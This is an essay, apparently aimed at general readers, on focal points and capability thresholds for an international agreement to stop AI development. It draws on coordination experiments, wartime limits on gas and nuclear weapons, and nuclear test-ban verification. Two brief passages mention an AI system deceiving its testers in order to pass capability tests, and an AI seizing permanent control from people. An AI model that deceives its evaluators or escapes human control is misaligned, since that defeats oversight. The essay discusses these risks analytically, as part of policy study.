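# Focal points and capability thresholds in agreements to stop AI development

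## What a focal point is, and why a deal needs a place to stop

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people settle on without agreeing in words, because each expects the others to find it obvious. The idea comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Writers on strategy have long applied it to rivals who must stop somewhere short of all-out conflict. It matters for AI because some researchers and campaigners want states, chiefly the United States and China, to make a deal limiting AI development. Such a deal needs a stopping line that the parties agree not to pass, set at a level of AI capability or of a stand-in for it such as computing power.

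AI capability rises gradually, which makes it hard to choose where to stop. Each new system is somewhat better than the last at tasks such as programming or planning an experiment, and the next one may be only a little more dangerous than the current one. Two states that distrust each other might both want to stop and still fail, because there are many places to stop and neither knows which one the other would hold to. Signing a treaty does not fully solve the problem, because if nobody can remember why the negotiators chose a particular line, somebody will propose a small revision, and later another.

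### Meeting without a plan

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) begins with a man who loses his wife in a department store when they haven't agreed on a place to meet. He cannot simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she expects him to go, and his choice depends on what he thinks she expects. They need a meeting place so obvious that each is sure the other is sure of it.

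Schelling put a harder version to an informal sample, many of them students at Yale. You must meet somebody in New York City on a given date, with no place or hour fixed and no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling explained the choice of Grand Central in Steelman's 2005 interview *Thomas Schelling*. Students from the men's and women's colleges of New England used to meet in New York for dates, and their trains all went to that station. When he asked later students the same question, they almost never gave that answer. A focal point depends on the group and the time, and it is an open question how much of what seems obvious in Washington also seems obvious in Beijing.

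Game theorists call the underlying condition common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. This is much stronger than a shared belief. Suppose the store's manager whispered "the information booth" to the husband and then, separately, to the wife. Both would know the place, but neither would know that the other knew. A large sign naming the booth would solve their problem, since anyone who reads it can see that everyone else can read it too. American and Chinese officials might each privately think a certain level of capability too dangerous, but neither side would have reason to expect restraint from the other until each could see the other's view and knew that its own was visible.

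Prominence helps an option stand out, but Schelling found that uniqueness may matter more. When people had to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. Another of his puzzles closely resembles the problem of making a deal. Two commanders each send troops to occupy a line on a map. The troops fight if the lines overlap, and they also clash if the lines leave a gap, so both commanders do well only if they name the same line. Fourteen people on each side drew their line exactly along the river, while the fifteen who avoided the river drew fourteen different lines.

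Unlike the commanders in the puzzle, states can talk, but Schelling thought that focal points matter even when the parties can communicate. In most negotiations, each side would accept a range of outcomes rather than go home with nothing, and the other side knows it. Each side might therefore expect the other to retreat from any particular demand. To stand firm, a negotiator needs a position that differs in kind from those around it, which he can defend by asking, "If not here, where?" Someone who has demanded 60 per cent can fall back to 50 and hold firm there, but if he falls back to 49, the other side will assume that he is going to keep conceding.

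### Fences on a slippery slope

That last example concerns a slope, and Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) explains the mechanism with a story. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He reasonably accepts, because a man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's pacifism is still harmless and the money can save lives. The offer then repeats. In the story, Gandhi is comfortable at any stage with becoming up to five points more murderous than he is at that moment, but no more.

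The original Gandhi, at 100, plans to take five pills and stop at 95. But by the time he decides about the sixth pill, he is at 95 and has no objection to 90, and at 90 he will have none to 85. He is content with each step when he takes it, yet he ends up a murderer, which the original Gandhi would have given anything to prevent. He could avoid this by refusing the first pill, but he would give up five million dollars that he could have taken safely. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to bind himself to stop at 95 before he starts, either by swearing an oath or by giving his dearest possessions to a friend with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Such a boundary is a Schelling fence, a focal point on a slippery slope. People hold to it because no stopping place beyond it is equally obvious.

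The slope is slippery only if each step reduces people's willingness or ability to resist the next one. AI development plausibly meets this condition, since every advance brings in revenue, makes firms and armies more dependent on the systems, and creates people whose living depends on the next advance. A government that has accepted one more step may therefore be less able to refuse another.

Alexander's second example shows why the choice of stopping point matters as well as the promise to stop. A man playing a computer game means to stop at midnight. Each extra ten minutes, considered alone, seems worth it. But if he treats midnight as the only credible stopping time, when midnight comes he must choose between going to bed and probably playing until dawn, so he goes to bed. At 12:01 he could try to commit himself to stopping at 12:10, but little distinguishes 12:10 from 12:20.

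### Obvious, checkable, dangerous

A stopping line for AI can be obvious, meaning that each party expects the other to treat it as the place to stop. It can be checkable, meaning that each party can find out whether the other has crossed it. And it can mark real danger, meaning that systems beyond it are far more dangerous than systems short of it. A line can have any of these properties without the others, but people who argue about such lines often confuse them.

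A rule might forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10^26 FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The number is a fairly obvious choice because it is a power of ten. When Schelling asked 41 people to name a sum of money and try to match one another, all but three named a power of ten. Inspectors could perhaps check compliance by counting chips and the hours they run. But 10^26 may not be the point at which anything dangerous begins. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts responded to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. They widely agreed that training compute, the total computation used to make a system, is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not be the only basis for deciding whether a system is unacceptable. Some still liked it because it is easy to measure and outsiders can verify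 it, while others thought it was easy to game and would quickly go out of date.

By contrast, everyone would understand a ban on any AI "smarter than people", but no inspector could apply it, because present systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A third kind of rule might forbid systems that can reliably deceive the staff who test them. That ability could be a fairly precise sign of real danger, but two suspicious governments would not think of this rule first, and a system that had the ability might use it to pass the test.

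An obvious answer can also easily stop being obvious when people are given more details. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a tax of $25 without speaking, and twelve of sixteen respondents chose shares in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an even split. Schelling observed that a bargainer who dislikes the obvious outcome can do this on purpose, by adding definitions until no outcome stands out. A measure of AI capability built from dozens of test scores would give such a bargainer many ways to do so.

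### What happens in the laboratory

Schelling called his sample unscientific. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) ran controlled experiments on pure coordination games, in which both players earn the same reward whichever option they match on. They found that people coordinated far more often than chance would predict. According to a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, later experimenters have replicated the result many times.

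Matters change when the players disagree about where to meet. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs of strangers choose between options labelled X and Y. A pair won money only if both players chose the same letter, and the instructions, reproduced in the paper's web appendix, told them that matching was in the interest of both. When matching on either letter paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X. If a share *p* of one group and a share *q* of the other choose X, a random pair matches with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so 76 per cent on each side gives a match about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the players flipped coins.

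Crawford and colleagues then raised one player's reward on each letter, so that one player did better if both chose X and the other did better if both chose Y. When the larger reward was $5.10 and the smaller $5, the expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent. It was 46 per cent when the larger reward was $6, and 47 per cent when it was $10. All three rates are below the 50 per cent expected from coin-flipping, which can happen only when the two groups lean in opposite directions. At $6 and $10, most players on both sides chose the option that favoured them, but at $5.10 the players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than the others did. Parravano and Poulsen later tripled the stakes, on the theory that people would use the label more when more money was at stake, but in games with opposed preferences people did not use it more.

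Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, suspected that the abstract choice between letters was part of the problem, so they designed a game more like a negotiation. Two players sat at opposite ends of an on-screen grid, nine squares by nine, that held discs of different value. Each player claimed discs without seeing the other's claims. If their claims didn't overlap, both kept what they had claimed. If any did, both got nothing. In some games one disc lay near each player, which suggested the rule "take the one close to you". In others the discs lay midway between the players, and no rule stood out. The table gives the share of the available money that players could expect to earn.

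| Value of the two discs | One disc near each player | Discs midway |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The cue still helps when interests differ, but less as the difference grows. At 10 and 1 the effect is no longer statistically significant.

A further experiment tests whether the damage comes from the unequal rewards or from disagreement over which outcome is best. In *The pizza night game*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) gave 200 participants games in which one player would earn more than the other wherever they matched, so the rewards were unequal but the players had no disagreement over where to match. Of those who claimed a single disc, 93 per cent of the favoured players and 88 per cent of the disfavoured ones took the near disc, close to the 94 per cent in games with equal rewards. When the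 players preferred different outcomes, the figures fell to 57 per cent among players whose near disc was the valuable one and 70 per cent among the others. It is odd that people would hold back from an advantage, but Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, again found some players declining the advantage that the cue gave them.

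For a leader and a follower in AI, the lead may matter less than whether the two rank the possible stopping points differently, which they probably do. A halt on all new training would preserve the leader's advantage, while a cap some way above today's best systems would let the follower catch up. Laboratory results suggest that two such states could both see an obvious stopping point and still fail to settle on it. Uncertainty about who gains from each stopping point does not help either. In a 2019 experiment that Isoni and colleagues review, players who did not know each other's payoffs used the cue less than players who knew their interests clashed.

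The subjects in these experiments could not talk, but states can, and communication changes a great deal. In a 1993 study by Cooper and co-authors, described in the same review, two players had to match on one of two outcomes, each worth 600 points to one player and 200 to the other. The outcome that favoured the first player occurred 19 per cent of the time in silence and 96 per cent of the time when that player could send a single, non-binding message. A state that proposes a line early and publicly may gain a similar advantage, though its rival can reply. A 2014 experiment by the four researchers who had designed the on-screen table gave players 90 seconds to make proposals and counter-proposals. These players cared first about leaving no money unclaimed and then about keeping the shares even. When several agreements did equally well on both counts, the position of the discs affected only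 who got the larger share.

This counts against Schelling's view that obvious cues carry over into open negotiation at full strength, and it makes the merits of a line matter more than how conspicuous it is. But these laboratory experiments don't show how well people keep to a line once they have chosen it, because each agreement took effect as soon as the players reached it, and none of them had to keep it for ten years while suspecting the other of cheating.

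### Where danger begins

One candidate for the line, the danger edge, stands out because of its merits. It is the point at which AI capability becomes existentially dangerous, meaning sufficient for an AI system to take control from people permanently, or to let people cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. If both governments believe that crossing it would probably ruin them both, then stopping short is better for each of them, whatever else they disagree about. People are good at finding outcomes that are better for everyone involved. In the pizza night experiment, when one way of matching paid both players more, 89 per cent of those who claimed a single disc took the better one. Even when nearness favoured the worse outcome, 80 per cent did.

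But nobody knows where the edge is. The definition covers two different routes to disaster, and a system might be able to help a terrorist design a pathogen long before it could outmanoeuvre a government, or the other way round. The danger also depends on circumstances, such as how well people guard their computer networks, how fast they can make a vaccine, and how many copies of the system are running. The same capability could therefore be survivable in one year and fatal in another. Nobody can find the edge by trial and error, because the trial that finds it may cause the catastrophe. Tests that stop short of the edge can show at most that a given system did nothing dangerous on the tasks the testers thought to set.

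The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risks are lacking and that the limits of current testing complicate any capability threshold. They also worried that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Governments would be tempted to do the same.

If American experts put the edge in one place and Chinese experts put it much further on, a deal to "stop before the edge" would give the parties two different lines, and they would be in the same position as the commanders in the puzzle who draw different lines. The parties could leave a safety margin and stop well short of anyone's estimate. But the width of the margin is a matter of degree, so a state that wants to take one more step can always argue for a slightly narrower one.

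Despite these difficulties, one claim is that the danger edge is a natural line, because stopping there would leave each side most of the benefits of AI and spare both the worst of the harm. Each state would then have its own reason to respect the line, even if it put little faith in the other's promises. The opposing claim is that a deal should stop capability at an earlier, clearer line instead of letting it climb toward the edge. A state just short of the edge could also break the deal quickly, because it would have very little further to go.

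## Gas and nuclear weapons: limits that held in war, and some that did not

War is a harder test of a limit than any laboratory game, because the parties badly want to win and no court can make them stop. Some limits have held even so. Germany and Britain had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but never used them against each other's forces, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Other limits failed. Germany and Britain also began the war by promising to bomb only military targets, and within a year they were bombing each other's capitals.

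### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling explained why the two sides settled on using no gas at all. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for the defending army, or only after a warning, and some of those rules might have been fairer. But enemies at war can rarely negotiate, so each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and a wrong guess might have ended restraint altogether. With "no gas", neither side had to guess. He concluded more generally that limits reached without full negotiation must differ from the alternatives in kind, not merely in degree. Such a limit may favour one side or inconvenience both, and still be the only one they can find.

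A complete ban is also easier to police than a partial one. A single gas shell violates "no gas", but under a rule that allows "some gas", a commander who shells a village can claim he was aiming at the soldiers in it. Schelling was more concerned that when one side introduced a new kind of weapon, the enemy would conclude that the old limit no longer held, and neither side would know whether they could find another.

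States still need a reason to obey a simple rule. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed chemical weapons in war, but Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), that the treaty only supplied a rule that both sides could keep if they chose, with retaliation in kind as the penalty. Japan's conduct fits this view, since its army used gas in China, where the enemy could not retaliate with gas.

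Both sides observed several limits in the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. American aircraft did not bomb beyond the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, and the United States used no nuclear weapons. The other side did not attack American bases in Japan or bomb the port of Pusan, on which the American and South Korean armies depended. Within those limits, both armies fought as fiercely as in the world wars. Schelling (2005), in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, recalled that the Chinese followed a rule that their bombing missions had to start from North Korea. To comply, aircraft from bases in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

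Although the ground was much the same a few miles north and south of the Yalu, the river mattered because an army that crossed it would have had no obvious place to stop. The Chinese therefore could not have treated even a small crossing as minor. Schelling saw the same logic in American help to the French in Indochina, which was limited to equipment, with no combat troops. A government that sends some soldiers has no easy way to show that it will not send more, even if an economist could call equipment and men interchangeable.

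### Small nuclear weapons

By the end of the 1950s, American designers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so not all nuclear weapons were set apart by the damage they did. Some planners concluded that a small nuclear shell was just another form of artillery. Schelling agreed with them about its effects, but argued that small nuclear weapons were still different because there was a tradition of treating them as different. Each side expected the other to treat any nuclear explosion as a new kind of war, and that expectation gave the line between nuclear and conventional weapons its authority.

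He proposed a test in which several people each write down a limit on nuclear weapons, in whatever detail they like, and win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who proposed a maximum size or a list of permitted targets would match few others or none, and that simple limits such as "none at all" would do much better.

If the line rests on expectations, a government can weaken it on purpose. Schelling suggested in 1960 that a government might do this by using nuclear explosives to move earth in poor countries until people grew used to them. As Schelling recalled, officials and experts who wanted to keep the line opposed the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills with radiation and does relatively little damage to buildings, because commanders would be tempted to use it where other nuclear weapons were forbidden. In the 1970s they also dismissed a plan to generate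 clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. They thought that even a harmless nuclear explosion would make the next one easier to accept.

So a line can hold even where danger does not rise sharply. This helps the case for stopping AI development at an early and somewhat arbitrary point, but weakens the case for stopping at the danger edge. That edge is defined by effects, its position is uncertain, and capability increases gradually across it. On Schelling's account, a promise to stop there looks more like "some gas" than "no gas", unless the parties can tie it to an event that everybody would recognise.

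### Convention or conscience

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, gives a rival explanation for the nuclear line. She points out that fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against enemies who had none. It accepted a humiliating defeat in Vietnam without using them, and McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear response had played very little part. Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo, by which she means a belief that using the weapons is wrong, rather than just a habit of not using them.

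In her later article, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) objects to the focal-point explanation. She argues that focal points are not natural but depend on culture and politics, so somebody had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. She gives much of the credit to anti-nuclear campaigners, states without the bomb and the United Nations, who pressed for a ban while the United States resisted. Schelling could accept most of this, because he also called the line a convention, but he said much less about where it came from.

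To separate a moral norm from self-interest, Tannenwald looks at the reasons officials gave in private. Officials moved only by interest should have discussed the number of bombs available, the targets, the risk of a wider war and the alternatives. If a norm influenced them, some should also have mentioned the prohibition itself, saying either that outraged allies and voters would punish them for breaking it or that using the weapon is something one simply does not do. Only the last reason counts clearly against Schelling, because an official who holds back for fear of others' outrage is responding to their expectations, whatever he privately thinks of the weapon.

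All of these reasons appear in the records on Korea. Truman's Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the stockpile too small to use in Asia and saw few useful targets. Truman later said he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Eisenhower, who succeeded him in January 1953, had no such qualms about smaller weapons and wanted to destroy the taboo. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons false, but conceded in March 1953 that world opinion made an atomic bomb unusable for the present. In May the National Security Council approved a plan under which, if the peace talks failed, American troops would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions and then hit them with atomic weapons. The Chinese agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later. If the talks had failed, the United States might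 have broken the limits on both gas and nuclear weapons, so luck explains some of the restraint that both theories are used to explain.

Private reasons are imperfect evidence, since people present prudence as principle and sometimes do the reverse. A case in which the theories predict different behaviour would be better evidence. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, look for one in precise, low-yield nuclear weapons. By one estimate they cite, an American strike on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with older missiles and perhaps as few as 700 with precise ones. Leaders who hold back only because nuclear weapons kill civilians should become more willing to use the precise ones, while leaders who think all nuclear weapons are forbidden should not.

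But this does not show whether the restraint is a taboo or a convention, because a convention against all nuclear weapons also covers the precise ones. The way states behaved after one of them had crossed the line would help to show which it is. A convention gives a state little reason to hold back once its enemy has stopped doing so, while a moral belief still gives it the same reason. Fortunately, no such case exists. Surveys are a weak substitute, and they conflict. Goddard and Larkin describe one experiment that found little sign of a taboo among Americans asked about a nuclear strike on al-Qaeda, and another in which Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion in an uninhabited area.

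The Eisenhower records seem to support Schelling's view, at least for the early years, because men who thought the line foolish still felt bound by it. Neither scholar found much evidence that officials during the Korean War were trying to start a tradition, but the line grew stronger with time, and by 1964 President Johnson cited nineteen years without nuclear use as a reason to continue. A line for AI would begin without such a history, and the public would have no event like Hiroshima to help them understand its purpose.

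### Bombing cities, 1939 to 1940

The restraint on bombing eroded gradually. On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, US President Roosevelt (1939), in *An Appeal to Great Britain, France, Italy, Germany, and Poland to Refrain*, asked the powers not to bomb civilians in unfortified centres of population from the air. Several governments replied that they would bomb only military targets. By 18 September Roosevelt (1939), in *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, was expressing shock that German aircraft had bombed Polish towns of little military importance.

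The limit lasted longer between Britain and Germany. *Airpower in 20th Century* says that the first British raids targeted German warships and the first German raid on England targeted airfields, although the Royal Air Force would have preferred to attack the arms industry of the Ruhr. Heavy losses in daylight then pushed the British towards night raids, in which crews struggled to hit small targets. In May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing more than 800 civilians. *A Necessary Evil?* (Land, 2018) says that the British War Cabinet responded by sending bombers against Germany itself, to attack oil installations in the Ruhr.

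That summer the German air force concentrated its attacks on the Royal Air Force, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Blitz of 1940*. On the night of 24 August some of its bombs fell on central London, probably by mistake. British bombers flew to Berlin the next night, and on 7 September the Germans began the mass bombing of London. In December, after a German raid devastated Coventry, the British deliberately aimed at the centre of a German city, Mannheim.

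At almost every step, someone could describe the new attack as a small extension of the last one or a fair reply to it. An oil plant is a military objective, and perhaps a railway yard is too, but workers live beside both. RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of these decisions during the Cold War that describes the shift to indiscriminate bombing as gradual and looks for causes that might recur.

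The contrast with the ban on gas, which the same two enemies kept throughout, supports Schelling less strongly than it appears to, because the limits on gas and bombing differed in more than how clearly they were drawn. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Legro emphasises what each armed service believed wars were for. British air commanders had built their service around bombing an enemy's homeland, whereas few commanders anywhere wanted gas. His book *Cooperation under Fire* adds the case of submarine attacks on merchant ships, which fits Schelling badly. The powers had agreed to a fairly exact rule that a submarine had to see a merchant crew to safety before sinking the ship, but it collapsed soon after the fighting began. A submarine that surfaced to do this exposed itself to attack, so the rule took away most of the weapon's value,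 and a clear limit that does this can fail faster than a vague one.

### The red line in Syria

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama said that his calculations would change if the United States saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used. That wording made the limit depend on how much was moved or used, rather than on whether any was. In June 2013 the White House concluded that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale several times, killing perhaps 100 to 150 people, and responded by increasing its support for the rebels. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack struck Ghouta, a district outside Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, though other counts were lower.

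Obama decided on air strikes and then asked Congress to authorise them, which it seemed unlikely to do. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and on 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on terms. Syria joined the treaty banning them and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. Critics say that Obama let the crossing go unpunished. His defenders reply that the threat of strikes removed far more gas than the strikes could have destroyed. Both are right, so the case is a poor example of an unanswered crossing.

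The attacks resumed, and international investigators traced several chlorine attacks from 2014 onward to government forces. Chlorine has many civilian uses, so Syria could lawfully keep it, though using it as a weapon was still forbidden. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and President Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on the airfield the attack had come from. Further chlorine attacks followed, including one in Douma in April 2018 that killed more than 40 people. The United States, Britain and France responded by striking three sites. The Syrian government denied responsibility throughout. The 2017 strike had not stopped the chemical attacks, perhaps because damage to one airfield mattered little to a government fighting to survive.

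In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that some threats are persuasive by themselves and others are bound to look like bluffs. He also thought a country's reputation for carrying out its threats was one of the few things worth fighting for. On that view, American hesitation over Ghouta would have weakened American threats elsewhere, and some critics did blame that hesitation for Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later.

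Daryl Press disputes the general claim in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He read records of what German leaders said to one another about Britain and France during crises before the Second World War, and what American and British leaders said about the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. If reputation matters, these leaders should have discounted threats from an opponent who had backed down before. Press found that they mostly judged a threat by whether the opponent had the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western leaders took his later threats no less seriously.

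Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), used statistics on military disputes between states and found that a country that had backed down was more likely to face a new challenge. They argue that studies of crises begin too late, because a state with a strong reputation may never be challenged at all. Past conduct may also shape what leaders believe about an opponent's interests, so Press's two explanations are hard to separate. Their own method can't show what the challengers were thinking, and a state that retreats may be vulnerable in ways the data don't capture.

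Both findings can be true. Backing down may invite more tests without convincing anyone that the next threat is empty. A party that overlooks a small violation of an AI deal should therefore expect others, even if its threat to respond to a large one remains believable. Crimea is weak evidence either way, because Russia had troops there and far more at stake than the United States did.

### Using a weapon and acquiring a capability

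Gas and nuclear weapons leave evidence when somebody uses them. Investigators may argue for months over who fired a shell, as they did in Syria, but the dead and injured show that an attack took place. A limit on AI would forbid a state from acquiring a capability, which the state could do inside an ordinary data centre without outsiders seeing anything. Even the developers might not learn what a system can do until some time after they had trained it.

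Stockpiles also helped the wartime limits hold. Britain and Germany both had gas ready to use, so each could retaliate quickly and neither had much to gain by using it first. Under an AI agreement, a party that complied would have no forbidden system to retaliate with, and might need months to build one while the violator used its own.

The 2013 agreement came closer to what an AI deal would require, because it banned Syria from possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. Inspectors confirmed that all the chemicals Syria had declared were destroyed, but they could not establish that the declaration was complete. The sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun came three years after the last declared chemicals had left the country.

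## Nuclear tests: a limit of 150 kilotons and a limit of zero

A nuclear test falls between using a weapon and acquiring one. It strikes no enemy, but it shakes the ground enough for instruments thousands of kilometres away to record it. States have tried two limits on underground tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet tests at 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size.

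### Why 150

The limit of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, is technically arbitrary. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) trace it to a few days of bargaining, mostly among Americans. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Kissinger learned that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, so he raised the offer.

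Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 kilotons was most likely chosen because it restricted American weapon designers the least. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since the largest tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test on a remote Arctic island. The limit did not take effect until 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested designs with two to seven times the permitted yield.

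Designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. People in the field call this the "whoops" clause.

### Measuring an explosion from a distance

An underground explosion sends pressure waves through the Earth. Seismologists measure the height of the waves at many stations, correct for distance and average the results into a magnitude, *M*. They then calculate the yield in kilotons, *q*, using the formula *M* = *a* + *b* log *q* + *c*. The constants *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known yield, and *c* corrects for the rock under the test site.

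The original American formula relied on tests in Nevada and the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks bigger than an equal one in Nevada unless *c* corrects for this. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island in 1965, the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

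This error is systematic, because it pushes every reading from one site in the same direction. Random errors remain even when the correction is right. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains what officials meant when they said American estimates were accurate to a factor of two. If the true yield is 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half of all estimates exceed the limit.

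The table gives the chance that a single lawful test appears to break the limit, if random errors follow the distribution the Office assumed. The right-hand column uses the accuracy seismologists could achieve at the well-studied Nevada site.

| True yield | Accurate to a factor of 2 | Accurate to a factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 kilotons | 2.5% | almost 0 |
| 100 kilotons | 13% | 0.1% |
| 125 kilotons | 30% | 9% |
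| 140 kilotons | 42% | 30% |
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 50% |

More accurate measurement helps show that a state testing well below the limit is complying, but it helps much less when a state tests at 140 kilotons. False alarms also become more likely as tests accumulate. The Office calculated that if the Soviet Union conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92 per cent chance that at least one would be measured at 225 kilotons or more. To keep the risk of a false alarm to 1 in 40 per test, a state whose tests were measured by the less accurate method would have to limit them to 75 kilotons, half of what the treaty allowed.

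Weapon designers had good reason to test close to the limit. Many of their warheads had yields well above 150 kilotons, and the closer a test comes to the full yield, the less they have to extrapolate. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, the seismologists Sykes and Cifuentes found that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size, all close to 150 kilotons. If an agreement capped the computing power used to train AI, developers would probably train close to the cap too, since they also gain from each step up to the limit.

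### A decade of accusations

As soon as the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring service began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the service's scientific panel accepted that it had to correct yield estimates for geology, but it chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. This made false alarms more likely, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

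Some critics thought even this correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had adjusted its formula instead of challenging the Soviets, so that tests that had appeared to be 300 kilotons now counted as lawful. The suspicion is understandable, because a government that changes its formula and then finds fewer violations looks as though it wants to avoid a dispute.

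But the evidence favoured the seismologists. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the incorrect claims of cheating on a failure to account properly for geology. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the best estimates put about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons, and that the same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Four of them could be compared with signals recorded in Norway, and all four agreed to within 30 per cent, though this is a small sample and the Soviets had chosen what to publish.

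Defence officials also told Congress that, with a factor-of-two uncertainty, a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The Office replied that a state that cheats cannot control whether a random error makes its test look larger or smaller. A 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below, and the chance of this happening in three such tests in a row is about 1 in 64,000. A systematic error is more dangerous, because a state that knew its rival's formula underestimated yields could exploit the error repeatedly. The remedy is to calibrate each test site with explosions of known yield. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data after ratification, but the Senate held up ratification partly because some senators did not trust the measurements.

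The Reagan administration wanted to measure tests at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable indicates the yield. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists attend one of its tests. CORRTEX put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. American officials insisted that the test was lawful, and they may well have been right, since CORRTEX was accurate only to a factor of about 1.3. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test, very close to the figures from the site.

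The experiments helped settle the dispute, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test seven weeks earlier.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute over measurement was largely a way for officials who wanted to keep testing to delay a complete ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that favoured such a ban, but a senior Pentagon official said much the same in 1988, soon after leaving office. If they are right, the 150-kiloton limit failed to build trust partly because these officials could exaggerate real uncertainty in the measurements.

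### From 1.8 kilograms to zero

Negotiations on a complete test ban began in Geneva in January 1994. *Unfinished Business*, a history published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how the five recognised nuclear powers privately tried to exempt small explosions. They mainly wanted to protect hydronuclear experiments. In these experiments, chemical explosives compress a bomb core that usually contains much less plutonium or uranium than a working weapon, so that a chain reaction begins but releases very little energy.

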